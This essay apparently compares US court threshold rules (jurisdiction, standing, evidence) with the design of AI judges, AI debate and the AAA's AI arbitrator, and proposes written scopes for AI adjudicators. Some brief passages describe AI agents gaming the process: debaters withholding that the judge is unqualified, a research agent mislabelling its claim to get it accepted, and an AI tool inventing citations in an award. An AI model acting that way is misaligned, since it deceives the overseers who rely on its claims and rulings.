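# Court threshold rules as a model for deciding what AI judges should rule on

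## What courts decide before the merits, and why AI judges raise the same problem

A threshold check is a test a court applies before it decides who is right. A federal judge in the United States may have to decide whether the court has power over this kind of dispute, whether the person suing has a right to sue, and whether the complaint describes a wrong that the law can remedy. Only a case that passes reaches the merits, which Merriam-Webster's law dictionary defines as "the substance of a case apart from matters of jurisdiction, procedure, or form" (*Merit*, 1996). The rules of evidence then limit what the judge or jury may hear.

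AI systems now do work that resembles judging, such as grading other models' answers, checking factual claims, reviewing papers and code, and drafting rulings. They often go straight to the merits. An operator supplies a question and a set of possible verdicts, and the system returns one. Courts have long experience deciding when a verdict would be premature, and some of it may apply to AI judges.

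### One lawsuit from filing to verdict

Suppose a baker in Ohio pays a Texas manufacturer $120,000 for an oven that she says never reaches the promised temperature. She files a complaint in federal court. According to U.S. Courts' public guide *Civil Cases*, a complaint describes the injury and explains how the defendant caused it, why the court has jurisdiction, and what the plaintiff (the party suing) wants the court to order.

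The manufacturer generally has 21 days to answer, and it can move to dismiss the case before answering. The judiciary's guide for journalists, also from U.S. Courts, gives the usual grounds. One is lack of jurisdiction. Federal courts hear only certain civil cases, including disputes between residents of different states over more than $75,000, so the baker's case qualifies. If the oven had cost $40,000, she would have had to sue in a state court, however bad it was. Another ground is lack of standing. The person suing must have a connection to the matter and have been harmed by it, so a customer who had only read about the oven would not have standing. The manufacturer could also argue that the complaint fails to state a claim, meaning that the law would give the baker no remedy even if everything in the complaint were true. A complaint about the oven's colour, under a contract that didn't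 mention colour, would probably be dismissed on this ground. Finally, the manufacturer could argue on purely procedural grounds that the baker did not deliver the papers properly.

None of these arguments requires the judge to find out how hot the oven gets.

If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Most civil cases end before trial, by settlement or by a judge's order. One such order, summary judgment, does reach the merits. A judge grants it when no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. If the baker's case goes to trial, the judge decides what evidence the jury hears. The judge admits the oven's temperature log. When the baker's lawyer asks the manufacturer's director about his divorce, the opposing lawyer objects that the question is irrelevant, the judge agrees, and the director does not answer. The jury then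 decides the merits, which here means whether the manufacturer is more likely than not responsible for the baker's loss.

A case stops if it fails the check for jurisdiction, standing or sufficiency of the claim. Relevance and reliability are checks on the evidence, so if the judge keeps out a reading from a broken thermometer, the trial goes on without it and the baker may still win.

### Dismissal is not defeat

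A court that dismisses a case for lack of jurisdiction or standing has not ruled on the plaintiff's claim. *Matula v. Wells Fargo & Company* (Gruender, 2026) is a recent example from the Eighth Circuit, a federal court of appeals. Thomas Matula sued his employer's retirement plan administrators over money that departing employees forfeit. Wells Fargo used the money to reduce its own contributions to the plan, but Matula argued that it should have gone toward paying plan expenses or correcting accounts. The trial court found that he lacked standing and dismissed the suit "with prejudice", which bars a plaintiff from bringing the same claim again.

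The appeals court agreed that Matula lacked standing. His lawyer had conceded that the complaint named no harm to Matula's account. But the court corrected the trial judge on two points. The judge had tested standing using the bank's reading of the plan rules, but should have assumed that Matula would win on the merits and then asked whether he had suffered an injury. The dismissal also had to be without prejudice, because a court that lacks jurisdiction generally cannot dispose of a claim permanently. The first error is easy to repeat outside a courtroom, because whoever runs a threshold check has usually already formed some view of the merits, and that view influences the check.

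Dismissal for failure to state a claim is harder to distinguish from losing the case, because it can end a claim permanently before anyone has heard any evidence. Under *Rule 41. Dismissal of Actions*, a federal rule, most involuntary dismissals count as "an adjudication on the merits" unless the judge orders otherwise; the exceptions are jurisdiction, venue and the absence of a necessary party. The phrase "on the merits" is misleading here, since *Dismissing Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 41* (2014) quotes research into the drafting history which found that the drafters used it only to mean the opposite of "without prejudice". An AI system that turns claims away therefore needs answers to two separate questions: whether anyone examined the claim, and whether the claimant may bring it again.

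### Four kinds of AI adjudicator

The claimant could also be an AI research agent, a system that designs and runs machine-learning experiments by itself. Suppose one reports that its new training method improves accuracy. A model trained with the method scored 74% on a test set, and a model trained in the standard way scored 71%. Before spending money on the method, a laboratory asks another AI to rule on the claim.

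The simplest choice is an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade a text. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes two settings. In direct assessment, the judge scores a single answer. In pairwise comparison, it receives an instruction and two responses, and selects one of the responses. Here the judge might compare the agent's report with a sceptical one and pick the better. It must select one of the two, so it cannot reject both.

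The laboratory could instead stage an AI debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent trains to win. The judge does not need to master the whole subject, because the debaters steer the exchange towards the point on which they disagree. For example, one agent might say that the new method works, and the other might reply that the gain came from longer training. The first would then have to produce the training times. The protocol depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

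Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with software in every role. A classifier acting as judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent each committed to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. However, neither agent could falsify a pixel, and the experiment did not show how well the method would work with human judges and arguments in ordinary language.

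An automated reviewer assesses submitted work such as a paper, a code change or a bug report. It typically returns comments, along with scores or a recommendation to accept or reject the work. It would review the agent's claim as it would a submitted paper.

An AI arbitrator decides a dispute between parties who have agreed to accept its ruling. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a similar research system, although it drafts rulings for a public body, the Polish National Board of Appeal. The system assesses a party's allegations one at a time, then combines the outcomes into a draft judgment with reasons. It has a separate label, "undecidable", for allegations that the case file has too little information to settle. The board would normally ask for more information about these instead of rejecting them as unfounded. A system with a single label for both would reject claims that only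 needed another document.

### A verdict where none is due

Few systems draw that distinction, and many give the judge no way to draw it. The pairwise prompts in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tell the judge to put correctness first, but the judge can answer only that response A is better or that response B is. Given two wrong answers, it must still name a winner. (Other questions in the study ask about each response separately.) Debate has the same weakness if the human must always pick a side, because catching one debater in a lie is poor evidence that the other is right.

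Even when an AI judge can answer "no preference", a comparison it cannot decide may still produce a winner. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) allows that answer because both candidates may be equally correct or equally incorrect, and forcing a choice would then add noise. But the procedure also shows the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and picks a winner at random if the two answers disagree.

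AI judges also rarely declare a tie when they have the option. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on 4.25% of single-turn queries, where ties included pairs of poor answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could answer A, B or tie on 7,000 pairs and chose a tie for 3.9%. When the same model scored responses separately, 67% of pairs tied, but direct comparison recovered real differences that the coarse scores had hidden, so the low tie rate does not by itself show a fault. Showing that a judge rules when it should not requires cases where declining is known to be correct.

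*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests whether models decline to answer when none of the options is right. Each item shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of several holdings (the legal rulings for which courts cite a case) belongs there. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere, so the right answer was "none". Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also declined 26% of the items that did contain the right holding, while every generative model declined fewer than 8%.

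AI judges sometimes rule on a claim even when they can recognise that the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 factual claims that a benchmark labels as having conflicting evidence. "Conflicting" was one of the permitted verdicts, and the prompt described it in detail and demonstrated it three times. The judges still declared the claim supported or refuted in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases. Xu then asked them afresh whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two judges gave usable results, and each recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims it had wrongly decided. No one has independently validated the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but labelling errors can't easily explain why these two judges ruled on claims where they could recognise a conflict. This is a reason to check for conflict in a separate step from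 the verdict, although none of the repairs Xu tried, including panel votes and confidence thresholds, removed the error.

A judge may also be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. *S2J* (2025) found that models judge answers more accurately when they are better at solving the problems themselves, though they still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved. Accuracy rises to around 95% when the judge is given the correct answer. For the training method, a judge that cannot rerun the experiment must rely mostly on what the agent chose to write.

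Some evidence points the other way. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the relevant evidence for their claims and left only passages written for other claims. Single judges, and a court-like procedure with an advocate, a challenger and an auditor, decided just 7% to 14% of the claims, and some of those verdicts may have come from knowledge the models acquired in training. Wholly unrelated evidence is probably easier to recognise than a near miss of the kind Demir planted. Here too, declining to rule reduced the number of correct verdicts. With the evidence restored, a judge with 27 billion parameters got 156 of 300 claims right, while a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family got 186. The larger model declined far more often and was no more accurate when it decided.

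Irving and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty for debate. They wanted the human judge to reward an agent for admitting ignorance only if it could defend the admission against its opponent. Otherwise, an agent could win any debate by answering "nobody can know." They also saw that it would be hard to audit whether agents admitted ignorance when they should, because an operator would notice agents constantly pleading ignorance but might not notice an agent that should have done so and did not.

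### The comparison with evidence law

The 2018 debate proposal mentioned legal argument as a useful analogy, because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and jurors who lack their knowledge. Cullen O'Keefe developed the point in a 2020 post on two AI safety forums. He argued that trials are among the few debates with high stakes, a human decider and strict limits on what the speakers may do. Parliaments and election campaigns also have high stakes, but they restrain speakers less and aim less at truth. Evidence law admits whatever is relevant, with exceptions, many of which exclude material that tends to mislead the people deciding the facts. One exception, for example, covers using someone's character to prove what they did on a particular day. Since a fallible human also decides an AI debate, the exceptions can serve as a list of arguments to watch for.

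O'Keefe suggested two uses for the list. Developers could train debaters not to make certain types of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge sees them. A mediator would work even if the debaters hadn't learned to avoid the arguments, but its mistakes are harder to catch because the judge doesn't know what was removed. For example, if a debater objects that the research agent's last three methods all turned out to be worthless, a mediator applying the character rule might strike the remark, and it is far from obvious that this would help the judge.

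On one forum, a commenter asked why anyone should think the rules had evolved towards truth, when a legal system has other purposes and its rule-makers can be wrong about which evidence misleads. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal and that the low bar for relevance fits it. Other aims mostly have their own rules. Time limits on lawsuits give finality, and the heavy burden of proof in criminal trials reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. He granted exceptions such as lawyer-client confidentiality, which courts read narrowly because it works against truth. This is a fair answer about what the rules are for, but it does not show that they work, and O'Keefe offered no measurement of whether excluding a type of evidence makes verdicts more accurate.

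On the other forum Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, found the idea sensible but warned that evidence law is specialised to guilt and innocence and might not generalise. Evidence law is broader than that, since the same federal rules govern civil trials like the baker's. His worry still applies, though, because courts shaped these rules around human witnesses and jurors, and another model that replaces the human judge may have different weaknesses.

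O'Keefe's comparison covers only the rules of evidence, not jurisdiction or standing. A mediator could remove every misleading argument about the new training method and still leave the ruling to a judge who cannot run the code.

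## Jurisdiction: is this the right adjudicator for this kind of question?

Subject-matter jurisdiction is a court's power over a type of dispute. In the United States, the Constitution lists the types of case that federal courts may hear, and Congress decides by statute how much of that jurisdiction to grant them. The Constitution's list includes suits between citizens of different states, for example, but the $75,000 threshold that the Ohio baker had to clear comes from a statute.

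The parties cannot waive these limits. Either side can object at any stage, even on appeal, and if neither does, the judge must raise the problem. A party loses most other objections if it raises them too late. For example, if the Texas manufacturer thinks an Ohio court has no power over it in particular (an objection to "personal jurisdiction"), it must say so at the outset or lose the objection.

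### How a losing plaintiff undid the judgment

*Capron v. Van Noorden* (1804) shows how far the rule goes. George Capron sued Hadrianus Van Noorden in a federal court in North Carolina, and the jury found for Van Noorden. Capron then asked the Supreme Court to reverse the judgment, arguing that nothing in the record showed that the federal court had power over the case. The record placed Van Noorden in a North Carolina county but didn't give Capron's citizenship or residence. Both men could therefore have been North Carolinians, in which case their dispute belonged in a state court. The Supreme Court reversed, and Van Noorden lost his verdict even though Capron had picked the court and the gap was in Capron's own case.

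Allowing late objections to jurisdiction can seem to reward carelessness, and it could tempt a plaintiff to keep a defect in reserve. Courts accept these drawbacks because the limits on jurisdiction protect people outside the lawsuit. When a federal court hears a case without jurisdiction, it usually takes the case from a state court, and the litigants have no right to give away the state's authority. The litigants also can't be relied on to enforce the limits, since both want a ruling and only the loser has a reason to object to the court that gave it.

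### Which limits have this effect

A jurisdictional limit can undo a finished trial, so it matters a great deal which limits count as jurisdictional. In *Arbaugh v. Y & H Corp.* (2006), Jenifer Arbaugh won $40,000 from her former employer, a restaurant business, for sexual harassment. Two weeks after the verdict, the company argued for the first time that it had fewer than 15 employees, the minimum for the federal discrimination statute to apply. The trial court thought it unfair to throw out the verdict so late, but believed it had to because it took the minimum to be a limit on its jurisdiction.

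The Supreme Court restored the verdict. It held that courts should treat a limit on a statute's coverage as jurisdictional only if Congress has clearly given it that status. Congress had not done so here, so the number of employees was an ordinary part of Arbaugh's claim, and the company could not wait until after trial to dispute it.

Some scholars doubt that jurisdiction means power. If a court wrongly concludes that it has jurisdiction and the case becomes final, later courts will nearly always respect the judgment. Critics infer that a court can create its own power by mistake, which would make "power" an odd word for it. Ryan Williams, in *Jurisdiction as Power* (2022), defends the older view by defining the power more exactly as the legal ability to change other people's rights and duties. A careless driver who injures someone may have a moral duty to pay, but a legal debt typically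 appears only when a court with jurisdiction enters judgment. The debt is real even if the court was wrong about who drove carelessly. The judge hearing the case must respect the limits on that ability. A later court is instead deciding whether to recognise a finished judgment, and it may have to act as if the first court had jurisdiction even if it did not.

Williams also argues that a limit can be jurisdictional even if the parties can waive it. Under his definition, a court without jurisdiction cannot issue a final judgment that binds the parties, but lawmakers can still decide whether the parties may waive a particular limit. Parties can waive limits on personal jurisdiction, for example. The designer of an AI adjudicator can also decide which limits are waivable, and will need a reason for each choice.

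### A written scope for an AI judge

The nearest equivalent to jurisdiction for an AI judge is a written scope that lists the types of question it may decide, the inputs it must have, and the highest stakes at which anyone may rely on its ruling. Each entry should rest on the system's measured performance on a validation set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. Congress can give a court a new type of case without evidence that judges handle such cases well. An AI judge has no comparable authority to rely on if its rulings turn out to be poor, so its operator needs that evidence first.

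Take the laboratory that wants a ruling on its research agent's new training method. Suppose its engineers have settled 300 earlier claims, all about image classifiers, by rerunning the experiments. Given the code and the logs of three training runs for each method, the AI judge reached the engineers' answer in 273 cases, or 91%. Its scope can then include claims about image classifiers that come with code and three runs per method. If a claim is about a language model or rests on a single run, the judge should return "outside scope", which leaves open whether the method works.

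An average can also hide poor performance on one kind of claim. If only ten of the 300 claims concerned medical images, the 91% is poor evidence about medical images, and the operator should probably leave them out of the AI judge's jurisdiction.

The same figures help set the ceiling on stakes. Suppose an engineer can settle a claim for $2,000 and the judge is wrong 9% of the time. If a wrong ruling wastes all the money at risk, the expected loss from using the judge is 9% of that money. Ignoring its running cost, the judge is cheaper than the engineer as long as this loss is below $2,000, which means up to about $22,000 at risk. At a 15% error rate, the ceiling would fall to about $13,000.

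Whether a user may waive a limit should depend on whom the limit protects. A researcher who wants a quick opinion for her own use can reasonably accept a ruling based on one training run. If the ruling releases the laboratory's money, her consent is not enough, because the laboratory bears the loss. Limits that protect other people have to be checked on every item, even if nobody asks. In an AI debate, for instance, neither agent, if trained to win, has a reason to point out that the judge is unqualified until it expects to lose.

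*Arbaugh* suggests that the operator should also state in the scope which breaches cancel a ruling if they are discovered afterwards. If every breach did, a research agent that lost could look for some breach that had been missed, such as a log file in the wrong format, and demand a new ruling, much as Capron did. A sensible scope might cancel rulings on the wrong type of question but require complaints about file formats to be made before the judge rules.

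A claimant may also describe its claim in whatever way gets it accepted. Federal courts generally accept the sum that a plaintiff claims in good faith, unless it is legally certain that she could not recover that much. An AI research agent could exploit similar leniency by labelling a claim about a language model as one about image classifiers. The operator can make this harder by basing the scope check on the code and logs rather than the agent's summary.

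### Authority and competence

Validation can show that a system decides certain questions competently, but not that anyone has given it the authority to decide them. An adjudicator can have either competence or authority without the other.

A federal judge with no scientific training has the authority to decide a patent dispute about a drug molecule, even though she has little competence in the subject. If she misunderstands the chemistry, her judgment still binds the parties unless a higher court reverses it.

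An AI judge may decide a question well and still lack the authority to bind the parties. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, announced a "Resolution Simulator" for construction disputes. One party submits its documents and receives a simulated decision, produced with the same reasoning and analysis as the association's AI arbitrator. The other party has not agreed to anything, so the result binds nobody, however good it is. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026), the association warns users not to confuse the two products.

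An arbitrator who has authority might also pass the work to an AI system that has none. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled a sole arbitrator's award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) treats the case mainly as a question of authority: an arbitrator may use AI for assistance but not delegate the core of the decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* puts more weight on the invented sources and notes that the issue was not whether AI use was itself a ground for annulment. Because the award had both defects, the case does not settle what should happen to a sound award that an AI system wrote and a human only signed.

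### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The AI arbitrator is a useful example because the association launched it with a narrow scope and then widened it. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) set out the limits at launch in November 2025. The dispute had to concern construction, involve two parties and be decided on documents alone, without live witnesses, and both parties had to opt in. The National Law Review reported a $25,000 limit on claims. These limits cover the type of question, the inputs and the stakes, which are all the entries in a written scope.

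The association chose the limits partly to test the system's accuracy and the human oversight. It had suitable data. The lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, writing in Law360 (2025), put the training set at about 1,400 documents-only construction cases, while Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) gave a figure of over 1,500 awards. Bates and Torres-Fowler add that such disputes are typically small and fairly standardised, with well-developed contracts that suit structured analysis. Construction is therefore a sensible place to start, but past awards are an imperfect standard of correctness because they include any mistakes the human arbitrators made.

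Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online, summarises the dispute, states the sum or other remedy it wants and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to AI-led arbitration. If it refuses, but the parties' contract already requires arbitration with the association, the case moves to the ordinary process under a human arbitrator and the claimant gets the fee back. In that case, refusal changes the adjudicator without ending the claim, an outcome that Capron's court could not offer him.

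If both sides agree, they take turns submitting written arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI system summarises each side's material, and the parties can comment on the summaries. Their comments can catch a misread invoice or a missing argument before it affects the result, but not bad reasoning, because the parties see only the final award and never the draft, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025).

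The AI system then drafts an award, including any damages and costs, with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the AI system selected from the association's roster, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and then signs the award. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, unless the association allows more time. Afterwards the arbitrator can correct clerical and arithmetical errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

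It is hard to tell from these steps how much the human decides. Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI system, while the association's *AI Arbitrator* page says the same tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Both descriptions are accurate if the arbitrator works through the evidence, but an arbitrator who approves drafts after a quick reading would in effect leave the decision to the AI system. The association's *Release Notes* (July 2026) report the repair of at least one relevant fault, a screen that had let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before they had finished a required review of the key issues.

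According to the same notes, the filing screens now warn users that the platform takes only claims for money and that binding arbitration is not available in California. Earlier, the software had wrongly turned away users with California addresses who wanted non-binding arbitration, which was allowed. This was a false dismissal, because the scope check excluded more cases than the limit it was meant to enforce. The filing form also had a consent problem because it selected a binding award by default. The association changed it so that users must choose deliberately.

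The association can remove a case from the platform if it decides that the case "does not fit", and the rules do not require either party to object first. This resembles a court's duty to check its own jurisdiction. But the rules set no ceiling on the size of a claim and do not mention construction, so a user has to find those limits in announcements and on filing screens. A single document listing each limit and the evidence for it would be easier to check.

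### The extension to commercial cases

The association has since opened the AI arbitrator to commercial cases, still limited to two parties and documents only. Commercial cases are a much wider category than construction and could include a dispute over unpaid software fees or the sale of a business. Good results on roofing contracts are weak evidence about how well it would decide either. Before the extension, Bates and Torres-Fowler had identified the difficulty that few other bodies of cases offer a well-defined set of disputes that arbitrators decided on documents alone.

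The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution for commercial and construction cases together. The FAQ on the same page attributes the early results to construction disputes. The association had also published nearly the same figures, from "early testing", in October 2025, about three weeks before the launch. The savings may well hold for commercial cases too, but time and cost figures don't measure whether the awards are right. To justify the wider scope, the association would need to run a test on commercial disputes that experienced arbitrators had decided independently, and break down the results by type of dispute.

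### What consent can supply

The AI arbitrator's process has authority because both parties agree to it. This is normal in arbitration, where consent is one source of the arbitrator's power and the parties can choose who decides, which questions the arbitrator may settle and whether the result binds them. But the parties' consent cannot give a court subject-matter jurisdiction, as Capron's case established.

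The two systems meet when someone asks a court to enforce an award or set it aside. Under the association's rules, any court "having jurisdiction thereof" may enter judgment on the award, but the parties' agreement does not give a federal court that jurisdiction. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a request to confirm or cancel an award must show its own basis for federal jurisdiction, even if a federal court could have heard the underlying dispute. Without that basis, the parties have to go to a state court.

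In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, the losing party asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly used AI to draft it. He argued that outsourcing the decision, whether to a person or a machine, exceeds an arbitrator's powers. According to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*, the court dismissed the petition on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the AI argument.

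Consent can determine who accepts an AI judge's rulings, but it does not affect how often those rulings are correct. If two companies agree to let a language model decide which of their bridge designs is safer, the agreement might bind them to the answer, but it gives the people who drive over the bridge no reason to trust that answer.

### A scope belongs to one model

A court keeps its jurisdiction when one judge replaces another. An AI judge's scope should not pass to its successor in this way, because that scope rests on measurements of a particular model. Newer models are usually more capable, but a test of research judgment suggests that a model can be strong in general and still weak at one type of question. A scope that suited the old model may therefore be unsafe for the new one.

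*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final set of 92 pairs used only labels in which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher. Baig and colleagues wanted to measure progress on a skill that automated safety research would need and where answers are hard to verify.

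The test is a limited measure of competence because its labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have picked the project that would have turned out better. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion, because the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. If the reader is right, a model with more time to reason and a search tool might qualify for a wider scope. The scope would then have to specify those conditions as well as the model, since the score would depend on both.

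The small number of pairs also makes it hard to compare models. A score of 60% on 92 pairs means about 55 correct answers, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so a successor that scored a few points higher or lower might be no different. An operator who replaces the model and keeps the scope is assuming that the new one does at least as well on every type of question listed, and a test this small could not confirm that. Fable 5's score would hardly justify letting it choose between proposals alone. A tester would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, and would need to run the new model on them before its first ruling.

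## Standing: who may ask for a ruling?

Even a court with power over a type of dispute will not hear everyone who wants to raise it. The person who sues must have standing, which in a US federal court means a personal stake in the outcome. Federal courts treat standing as a limit on their jurisdiction, so a judge must check it even if the defendant never objects.

### The three-part test

The standard statement of the test is in the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A federal statute required agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects that might threaten endangered species. In 1986 the government limited this duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas, and environmental groups sued to restore it for projects abroad. They had to show an injury that was concrete, personal to one of their members, and either present or about to happen.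 They also had to show that the injury resulted from the government's conduct rather than from somebody else's independent choice, and that a favourable ruling would likely remedy it.

Two members gave evidence. Joyce Kelly had visited Egypt in 1986 and hoped to go back to see the Nile crocodile, which she believed a dam project threatened. Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka and wanted to return to see the elephants and leopards. A lawyer asked when she would go, and she said she didn't know, because the country was in a civil war. The Court assumed that the projects endangered the animals but ruled that neither woman had shown an injury, because a plan to return "some day" did not make the harm imminent. A booked trip might have been enough. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, conceded that requiring plane tickets might seem trivial.

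The burden of proof also grows as a case goes on. A plaintiff can begin by alleging an injury in general terms, but she needs sworn statements of specific facts to survive a motion for summary judgment, and evidence at trial if the defendant disputes those facts. The Ohio baker would pass at every stage because she paid for an oven that doesn't work, the manufacturer sold it to her, and damages would repay her.

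### One false alert, two groups of plaintiffs

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered what counts as a concrete injury. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan Maxima in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, a credit agency, carried a warning that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people.

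Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The law requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate and lets consumers claim damages for wilful violations. The jury awarded each class member about $7,300, for a total of more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court found that only part of the class had standing. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people, including Ramirez, to potential creditors. They had standing because the harm closely resembled defamation, for which American courts have long allowed people to sue. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to any creditor in that period. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared such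 a file to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The 6,332 had also faced the risk that a lender would see the alert later. Such a risk can justify an order to prevent the harm if the harm is imminent and substantial enough, but the Court would not accept the risk alone as grounds for damages.

The class also made two claims about how TransUnion formatted its letters to consumers. Only Ramirez had standing for those, because he presented no evidence of how the letters affected anyone else.

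Four justices dissented. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), Justice Clarence Thomas thought it common sense that a letter calling someone a possible terrorist harms the recipient. He also argued that TransUnion had violated a duty it owed to each class member, and that this violation was enough of an injury for standing.

### Objecting is not an injury

In the Supreme Court case *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion challenged the agency's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. In 2016 the agency extended the drug's use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten and cut the required visits from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for the remaining visit. The plaintiffs neither prescribed nor took the drug, so they had to explain how rules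 for other people would injure them.

The doctors feared they would have to treat women with complications against their consciences. The Court replied that federal law already allowed them to refuse, and that they had not identified any doctor who had been made to provide such treatment against their conscience since 2000. The doctors also predicted lost time, more lawsuits and higher insurance costs, but the Court found these harms too speculative and too remote from the agency's decisions. The associations pointed to the money they had spent on studies and petitions about the drug, but the Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Otherwise, any group could acquire standing by paying for a campaign.

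The Court unanimously reversed the lower court's decision without ruling on whether the agency had acted lawfully. It also rejected the suggestion that these plaintiffs must have standing because otherwise perhaps nobody would, since in its view some questions belong to the political process.

### Why courts require a stake, and whether the test is neutral

These opinions rest mainly on the separation of powers. Courts decide the rights of particular people, while Congress and the president deal with general complaints about how the government behaves. Federal judges therefore refuse to give advisory opinions, and they refused even when George Washington asked for one in 1793.

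Another reason to require standing is that a real dispute improves the argument. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Court reasoned that parties with a personal stake present the issues more sharply. In the mifepristone opinion, Kavanaugh added that they bring concrete facts, so that judges do not decide legal questions in the "rarified atmosphere of a debating society". He also wrote that the people most directly affected should be able to choose whether and how to sue. Standing also limits the caseload. Kavanaugh rejected a system in which 330 million citizens could come to federal court whenever they believed the government was breaking the law. He was writing about the proper role of courts more than their workload, but the rule limits both.

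William Fletcher, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, criticized the "injury in fact" test in *The Structure of Standing* (1988). He argued that the test cannot be purely factual, because a judge has to decide which harms count. He thought judges should ask whether the particular law gives this plaintiff a right to enforce it, which is a question about the merits. A judge who answers it as a question of standing can hide a view of the merits behind what looks like a neutral check.

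*TransUnion*, decided three decades later, fits his criticism well. Congress had given consumers a right to accurate procedures and a right to sue, but the majority wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". That answer depends on a judgement about how much a false file matters before anyone reads it. In a dissent quoted in Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*, Justice Elena Kagan called standing under this ruling "a tool of judicial aggrandizement".

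Defenders reply that who may enforce a law is a different question from whether someone broke it. A judge can separate the two by assuming the plaintiff is right on the merits and then looking for an injury, as the appeals court did with Thomas Matula's pension claim. The mifepristone case supports this reply, since justices who disagree deeply about abortion all agreed that the plaintiffs lacked standing. But those plaintiffs' connection to the drug was weak under almost any definition of injury. The reply is much less convincing when the definition itself is in dispute, as it was in *TransUnion*.

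English law has a looser rule. A person who asks a court to review a public body's decision needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and judges often assess that interest together with the merits instead of before them. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The group had lost nothing, but the court allowed the challenge and found the aid unlawful. It took into account the importance of the issue, the group's expertise and the likely absence of any other responsible challenger. The US Supreme Court refuses to accept that last consideration. English judges control the number of cases partly by other means, including a short time limit and a requirement to get permission, which they refuse if the case is not arguable. This is fairer to campaigners with a good case, but a judge has to read something about every case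 before refusing it.

### Which of these reasons apply to AI

An AI debate is almost exactly the debating society that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid. The operator assigns each agent a side, and neither agent loses anything if the laboratory wastes its money on a worthless training method. Irving and colleagues propose giving each agent a stake by training it to win. Reward can replace injury as a reason to argue hard, but it does not help select the question, because debaters will argue just as hard about one that nobody needs answered. The baker, by contrast, sues because her oven failed, so there are facts to argue about before any lawyer gets involved.

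An operator can supply some of the missing context by tying the debate to a decision. For example, the operator could replace "Does the new method work?" with "Should the laboratory spend $20,000 using this method on this image classifier, given these logs?" Tying the debate to a decision borrows the idea of redress, because it requires that a ruling could change what someone does. Whether the question is clear enough to answer is a separate check.

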